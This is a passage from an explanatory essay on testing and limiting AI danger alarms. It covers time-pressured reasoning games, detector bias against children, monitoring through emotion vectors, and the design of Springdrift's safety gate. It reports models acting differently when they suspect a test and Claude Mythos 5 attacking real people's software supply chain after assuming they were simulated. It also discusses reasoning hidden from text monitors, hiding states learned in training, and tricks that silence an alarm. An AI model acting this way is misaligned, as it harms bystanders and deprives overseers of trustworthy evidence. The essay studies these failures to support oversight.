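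In the tests described so far, the situation did not change while the model thought. Wang and colleagues also built BombRush, a game in which thinking uses up time. The model moves one square at a time across an eight-by-eight grid with walls, looking for a hidden bomb that gives off signals about its distance and direction. Every token the model writes shortens the countdown, for example at a rate of five seconds per 500 tokens.

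The best plan therefore depends on how much thought each move needs. Crossing the grid from corner to corner takes at least 14 moves. For 14 moves, a model that writes 800 tokens before each one would need 112 seconds, while one that writes 200 would need 28. But the model that writes less could lose more time than it saved if it entered a dead end.

Wang and colleagues ran 100 games with each of four large open models in each version of the game. As the countdown progressed, QwQ-32B wrote much less before each move, and Llama-3.3-70B also wrote less. Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed, because its reasoning was short from the start. A version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 wrote less after its first move in every version of the game, including one with a treasure instead of a bomb and no time limit, so urgency does not explain all of the reduction.

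This is better evidence of adaptation than the experiment with urgent wording, because the models faced a real trade-off between thinking and acting. But a model that writes less doesn't necessarily decide well. Frazier and Yu's ideal decision-maker accepts weaker evidence as a deadline approaches, but it still acts on the most useful evidence it has. To show that a model does something similar, an experiment would have to find that its shorter reasoning saves more time than its extra mistakes waste.

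In the hardest version, the bomb moves and no longer gives off a continuous signal, so the model must either use a turn to locate it or keep walking based on old information. Like the impala in Nesse's example, the model loses time by looking more closely.

BombRush still doesn't test the situation that most needs an interrupt, in which new information arrives while the model is reasoning. The model learns the state of the grid and the remaining time only between moves. If the bomb moves while the model is writing, the model finds out only on its next turn, and nothing can stop a long chain of reasoning halfway. The algebra test does present an emergency that should interrupt the task, but it has no time limit, and the emergency is already in the prompt when the model begins. A car approaching the parked truck faces a deadline and an emergency together. The pedestrian may step out after the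 software has started reasoning about something else, and the car has to respond before that reasoning ends.

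## Testing and limiting a learned alarm

A learned alarm can be accurate overall and still miss children far more often than adults, or go off because of frightening words that have nothing to do with the danger. Testers can find such biases by changing one thing at a time and counting misses and false alarms separately. Designers can limit the damage from undetected biases by restricting what the alarm may do on its own. Every restriction has a downside, which is greatest when no person can respond in time.

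### Scenes that differ only in danger

An informative test uses pairs of scenes that differ only in whether they are dangerous. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made 355 such pairs showing a construction worker and an excavator. In one scene the worker was close enough for the machine to hit, and in the other he or she stood well clear. Zhou had two open models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, judge whether each scene was hazardous.

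Qwen called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and InternVL called all of them hazardous. Both models had the information to do better. Each answer depends on an internal score, which was higher for the dangerous scene in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. Zhou splits the average score into two parts:

score of a safe scene = b

score of a dangerous scene = b + Δ

The model outputs "hazard" whenever the score is above 0. If the safe scene scores 3 (b) and the danger adds 1 (Δ), the model raises the alarm for both scenes, even though it scores the dangerous one higher. In these models, b was high mainly because a worker and an excavator appeared together. The worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's distance in Qwen, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen labeled only 11% of the scenes hazardous.

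Testers should therefore record both the alarm and the score behind it. An alarm that sounds in every scene has a sensitivity (d′) of 0, which would wrongly suggest that the model had not noticed where the worker was. The score also helps testers choose a repair. Zhou made Qwen's decision depend on its internal representation of the worker's position. At the same hit rate, this raised the share of safe scenes Qwen passed from 36% to 58%, a better result than Zhou got by moving the threshold.

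The same Qwen model missed most of the unsafe buildings when it inspected earthquake damage because its criterion for raising an alarm was too strict, whereas its criterion for excavators was too lax. Adding fear made it miss fewer unsafe buildings but would probably make it raise more false alarms about excavators, so testers need to measure d′ and the criterion (c) for each kind of danger.

### Equal accuracy, unequal mistakes

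In a hypothetical example, engineers test a car's alarm on 200 scenes with an adult beside a parked truck and 200 with a child. The person steps into the road in half the scenes in each set.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Steps out, alarm | 93 | 69 |
| Steps out, no alarm | 7 | 31 |
| Stays put, alarm | 31 | 7 |
| Stays put, no alarm | 69 | 93 |
| Correct | 162 of 200 (81%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |
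| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | about −0.5 | about +0.5 |

Accuracy and sensitivity are the same for both groups. But the car brakes needlessly for adults more than four times as often as for children, and it fails to brake for endangered children more than four times as often as for endangered adults. The alarm requires more evidence to react to a child than to an adult. Similarly, players in the shooting experiments needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man.

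Accuracy would be even more misleading on a real road. If only 20 of every 1,000 encounters were dangerous, the alarm would be right about 93% of the time for children and 69% for adults. It would look much better for children, even though it protects them less, because nearly all encounters would be safe and it raises fewer false alarms for children.

### Who and where detectors miss

Real pedestrian detectors have uneven errors too. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight and found a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults. Size is a likely reason, because children take up less of the image and missed pedestrians tend to be small. Tests should also include wheelchair users. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for road safety, reports that their low profile can lead to missed detections.

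The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) found that several leading models of the time were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found no significant difference on average, but the average largely masked a gap that grew from 0.15% by day to 3.16% at night.

Detection also depends on posture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 images of pedestrians. The detectors were more likely to miss people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or appeared from the side. The side view is the most worrying, because a person seen from the side is often crossing the road. Hidden legs also caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body, and a parked car can hide the legs of someone standing behind it.

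A stricter threshold widened such gaps. For Cascade R-CNN, the detector with the fewest misses, raising the required confidence from 0 to 0.75 increased the overall miss rate from 1.2% to 10.8%. The gap in miss rate for people with a hidden knee grew from 1.6 to 12.6 percentage points. Engineers who change an alarm's threshold therefore need to compare the groups again.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues could not compare false alarms in the same way, because a person who does not exist has no age or posture. The truck test avoids this problem because every scene contains a person, and the alarm only has to predict whether that person will step out.

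Errors also vary by setting. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos that led to an accident and 259 that did not. Models that caught more dangers also raised more false alarms (a correlation of 0.64), which suggests that the models differed partly in how readily they warned. In home videos, the models caught a moderate share of dangers with few false alarms, but in road videos they warned almost indiscriminately. The researchers suspect that the models react to activity in general. That would help in a home, where an infant climbing out of a crib looks unusual, but not on the road, where the seconds before a crash look much like ordinary traffic.

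### Changing the emotion but not the danger

The reverse test keeps the danger the same and changes the emotional content, to detect incidental effects. Suppose a car's software reads its passenger's messages as well as its camera footage. Testers could replay the same footage of the truck while the passenger writes about either a friend's terrible crash or dinner plans. The two messages should be equally long, and a third version with no message would show how much any text affects the alarm. Steering experiments needed random vectors as controls for the same reason.

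If the crash story lowers c from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves d′ unchanged, it has made the alarm go off more readily without making it better at telling danger from safety. This is plausible because the fear vector in Zhou's earthquake experiment came from unrelated photographs and still changed how the model graded buildings. Testers should also try soothing messages, because unwarranted calm could make an alarm miss real dangers.

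Some emotional content, however, is evidence of danger. A passenger who screams may have seen the pedestrian first, so an alarm that ignored every scream would pass this test even though it missed useful evidence. The test must therefore change only content that could not bear on the danger.

### Unfamiliar dangers and a running clock

An alarm may do well on new photographs of familiar dangers and fail on a new kind of danger. To check for this, engineers can leave a whole category out of training, such as animals on the road, and use it only for testing. They also need to include safe but unfamiliar scenes in the test, such as one with a carnival float, because an alarm that reacts to anything strange would otherwise get a perfect score.

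The test must then run in real time. In one of Zhao and colleagues' videos, a cyclist is hit 1.5 seconds after a vehicle ahead begins to brake. The infant in the crib takes about eight seconds to fall. A warning counts only if it comes after the danger becomes visible and at least one second before the accident, so a model has half a second to warn about the cyclist and about seven seconds to warn about the infant. No model scored above 20% on the strictest measure, which requires the first warning to be on time and to name the right danger. Models that warned more readily missed fewer dangers, but most of the warnings they gave instead came too early.

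Even these scores are generous, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out the models' computing time, which was far too long for live use. A realistic test would include this time and count every late alarm as a miss. If an alarm detects 90 of 100 dangers with a false-alarm rate of 10%, its d′ is 2.56. If only 60 of those detections come in time, its useful d′ is 1.53.

### When a model suspects a test

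Another problem with staged emergencies is that a model may recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

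A model can behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

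Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested.

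It is unknown in which direction awareness of being tested shifts Mythos 5.2's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, a judge connected the model's internal awareness of a test to a choice it made. Anthropic did not report what the model would have chosen without that awareness.

The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a simulated one, can hurt people. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in versions where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm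 real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real.

A model that handles a staged fire well may have guessed what the testers wanted, and one that ignores the fire may have taken it for a drill. Engineers can reduce this problem by replaying records of real emergencies, or by running the alarm silently during ordinary work and logging when it would have sounded. A quick signal might be less affected by such guesses than written reasoning, because it comes before the model writes anything. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the "afraid" vector rises as much when the prompt reveals the test as when it doesn't.

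### Many copies of one alarm

Unlike human drivers, who have different histories, a thousand cars may all run the same network. Suppose each car has a 5% chance of missing a new kind of hazard. If the cars' mistakes were independent, about 50 cars would miss it, nearly always between 36 and 64. If their mistakes all depend on the same flaw, there is a 95% chance that none will miss it and a 5% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is 50 in both cases, but rescuers can plan for 50 crashes far more easily than for a 5% chance of 1,000.

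False alarms can also happen at the same time, as when Waymo's cars all requested help during the same power cut. Engineers should therefore simulate a whole fleet in the same unusual conditions before releasing an alarm, because testing one car cannot reveal a backlog of requests or a traffic jam.

A second alarm helps only if it makes different mistakes, and using another developer's model doesn't guarantee that it will. Qwen and InternVL have different designs, but both reacted to the worker and excavator appearing together. Requiring the two to agree would have left Qwen's false-alarm rate at 74%, because InternVL flagged every safe scene.

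A single update can correct every copy of shared software, which is an advantage over human habit. But an update can also spread a new fault to all of them, so it makes sense to try it on a few cars first.

### Setting off or silencing an alarm on purpose

Once people know what an alarm reacts to, some of them will exploit it. A prankster could stop a delivery robot with a cardboard cut-out of a child. Someone who wanted an agent to skip its checks could fill a document with reassuring language. In Zhou's earthquake experiment, subtracting fear from the model's internal activity eliminated its warnings. An attacker would need access to that activity to do the same, but emotion vectors also respond to ordinary text, which anyone can write.

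Silencing an alarm is harder to notice than setting it off, because an alarm is also silent when there is no danger. Operators can check for this by regularly testing the alarm on known dangers, much as people press the test button on a smoke detector.

Tracking where each message came from also helps. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and lets it delegate work to helper agents. One tool let a helper insert messages into the main agent's input as if the human operator had written them. The main agent noticed odd conversations and identified the cause, and Brady removed the tool. If an alarm responds to distress, a similar flaw could let another program trigger it by posing as a frightened user.

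### Monitoring emotion vectors

Anthropic proposes using emotion vectors as an early warning. A sharp rise in the "desperate" vector or a similar one during training or use could trigger closer scrutiny of the model's output. Desperation can occur in many situations, so this might catch problems that a list of specific forbidden behaviours would miss. The vectors could also reveal pressure that does not show in the text.

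The case for looking inside models is getting stronger because their written reasoning is becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads only text would miss any reasoning a model doesn't write out.

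However, such a monitor might often give false alarms. Because "desperate" also responds to other people's distress, an agent that answers a crisis line might trigger the monitor all day.

Anthropic warns that training a model not to use emotional language may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them, a form of deception that could spread to other behaviour. It recommends letting models express such states openly and choosing training texts that show people staying composed under pressure. If the warning is right, developers also need to be careful about penalising a model whenever the monitor is triggered, since that could reward it for keeping the vector's activation low while behaving just as badly.

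### Why Springdrift's readings cannot change its safety gate

Springdrift has a simpler version of such a monitor. After each work cycle, it calculates readings from 0 to 100 for desperation, calm, confidence, frustration and overall pressure. It infers these from events such as failed tools, repeated attempts and blocked replies, because it has no access to the model's internal activity. The agent sees the readings and may respond, for example by reducing the task or asking the operator for help.

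A separate safety gate checks what the agent reads, does and says. It scores each item on features such as whether it exposes a password, and by default it blocks anything above 0.55. (Brady calls this score D′, but it is unrelated to the sensitivity measure d′.)

Earlier designs let the affect readings adjust the gate's thresholds. Brady removed this link because an agent under high desperation needs a stricter gate. If pressure could loosen the gate, the agent could take the shortcuts that the readings are meant to detect.

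That argument rules out a link that loosens the gate, but a link that could only tighten it would be risky too. Blocked replies are the strongest contributor to desperation in Springdrift. A stricter gate would block more replies, which would raise desperation and make the gate stricter again. A badly set gate once blocked all output for several hours, including one-word replies, which is close to the first half of this loop. The readings showed calm at first because they did not include the gate's decisions.

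Brady then added that signal. In an example from April 2026, the desperation reading rose from 0% to 80% in two cycles while a faulty gate rejected everything. The calm reading was still at 83%, because each new cycle counts for only 15% of it. The readings made the fault visible, and the operator repaired the gate.

The readings also fail to detect pressure when the agent's work looks clean, as Brady acknowledges. This evidence all comes from one system with one operator and no comparison version, so it supports the reasoning behind the design more than it proves that the design works.

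### Three limits on what an alarm may do

Designers can limit an alarm by letting it only add caution. It may slow the car, widen a gap or trigger another check, but it may never permit something the ordinary rules forbid. A signal like desperation then could not justify cheating or skipping a safety check. Deciding what counts as cautious is difficult, since stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous. The rule also blocks some good evasive moves, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a child.

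A stricter limit is to let the alarm only call a person or a fallback, as SAGE does when its fear signal passes a threshold, and never choose the action itself. This works well for the infant in the crib if a parent is in the next room, but badly if the person called needs time to understand the situation or is already answering other calls. An automatic fallback responds faster, though its mistakes then matter as much as the alarm's.

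The loosest limit is to let the alarm act at once and have people review the action later. Reviewers need records good enough to reconstruct the decision, which is why Springdrift never deletes its logs. They also need to check a sample of moments when the alarm did not sound. Otherwise they will find false alarms but no misses, and their corrections will keep making the alarm less likely to sound.

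Suppose a pedestrian steps out 21 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and the alarm sounds at once. The car will reach the pedestrian in 1.5 seconds unless it slows down.

| Limit | What happens | Cost when no person can respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| Add caution only, by easing off the accelerator | The car hits the pedestrian at about 44 km/h | Mild caution may achieve almost nothing |
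| Call a remote operator, who needs ten seconds | The car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h | The alarm is useless without an automatic fallback |
| Brake hard and review later | The car stops after about 12 metres | A false alarm does its harm before anyone can cancel it |

The figures are for a car that slows by 1 metre per second every second when easing off and by 8 when braking hard. If the first limit allowed hard braking, it would also save the pedestrian, but with the same risk from a lorry close behind.

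The limits on an alarm should depend on the action it can take. Hard braking is brief and people can usually recover from a mistaken stop, so there is a good case for letting an alarm brake at once, provided that its authority expires after a few seconds unless new evidence renews it. A person or a slower check can then take over. But later review cannot undo the harm of mistakenly firing a weapon, deleting a hospital's records or giving a drug that could kill the wrong patient. If these actions require a person's approval, some people will be harmed while the system waits. Designers who choose that rule should estimate how many, and look for a safer first step that the alarm can take in the meantime, such as copying the records or giving oxygen.
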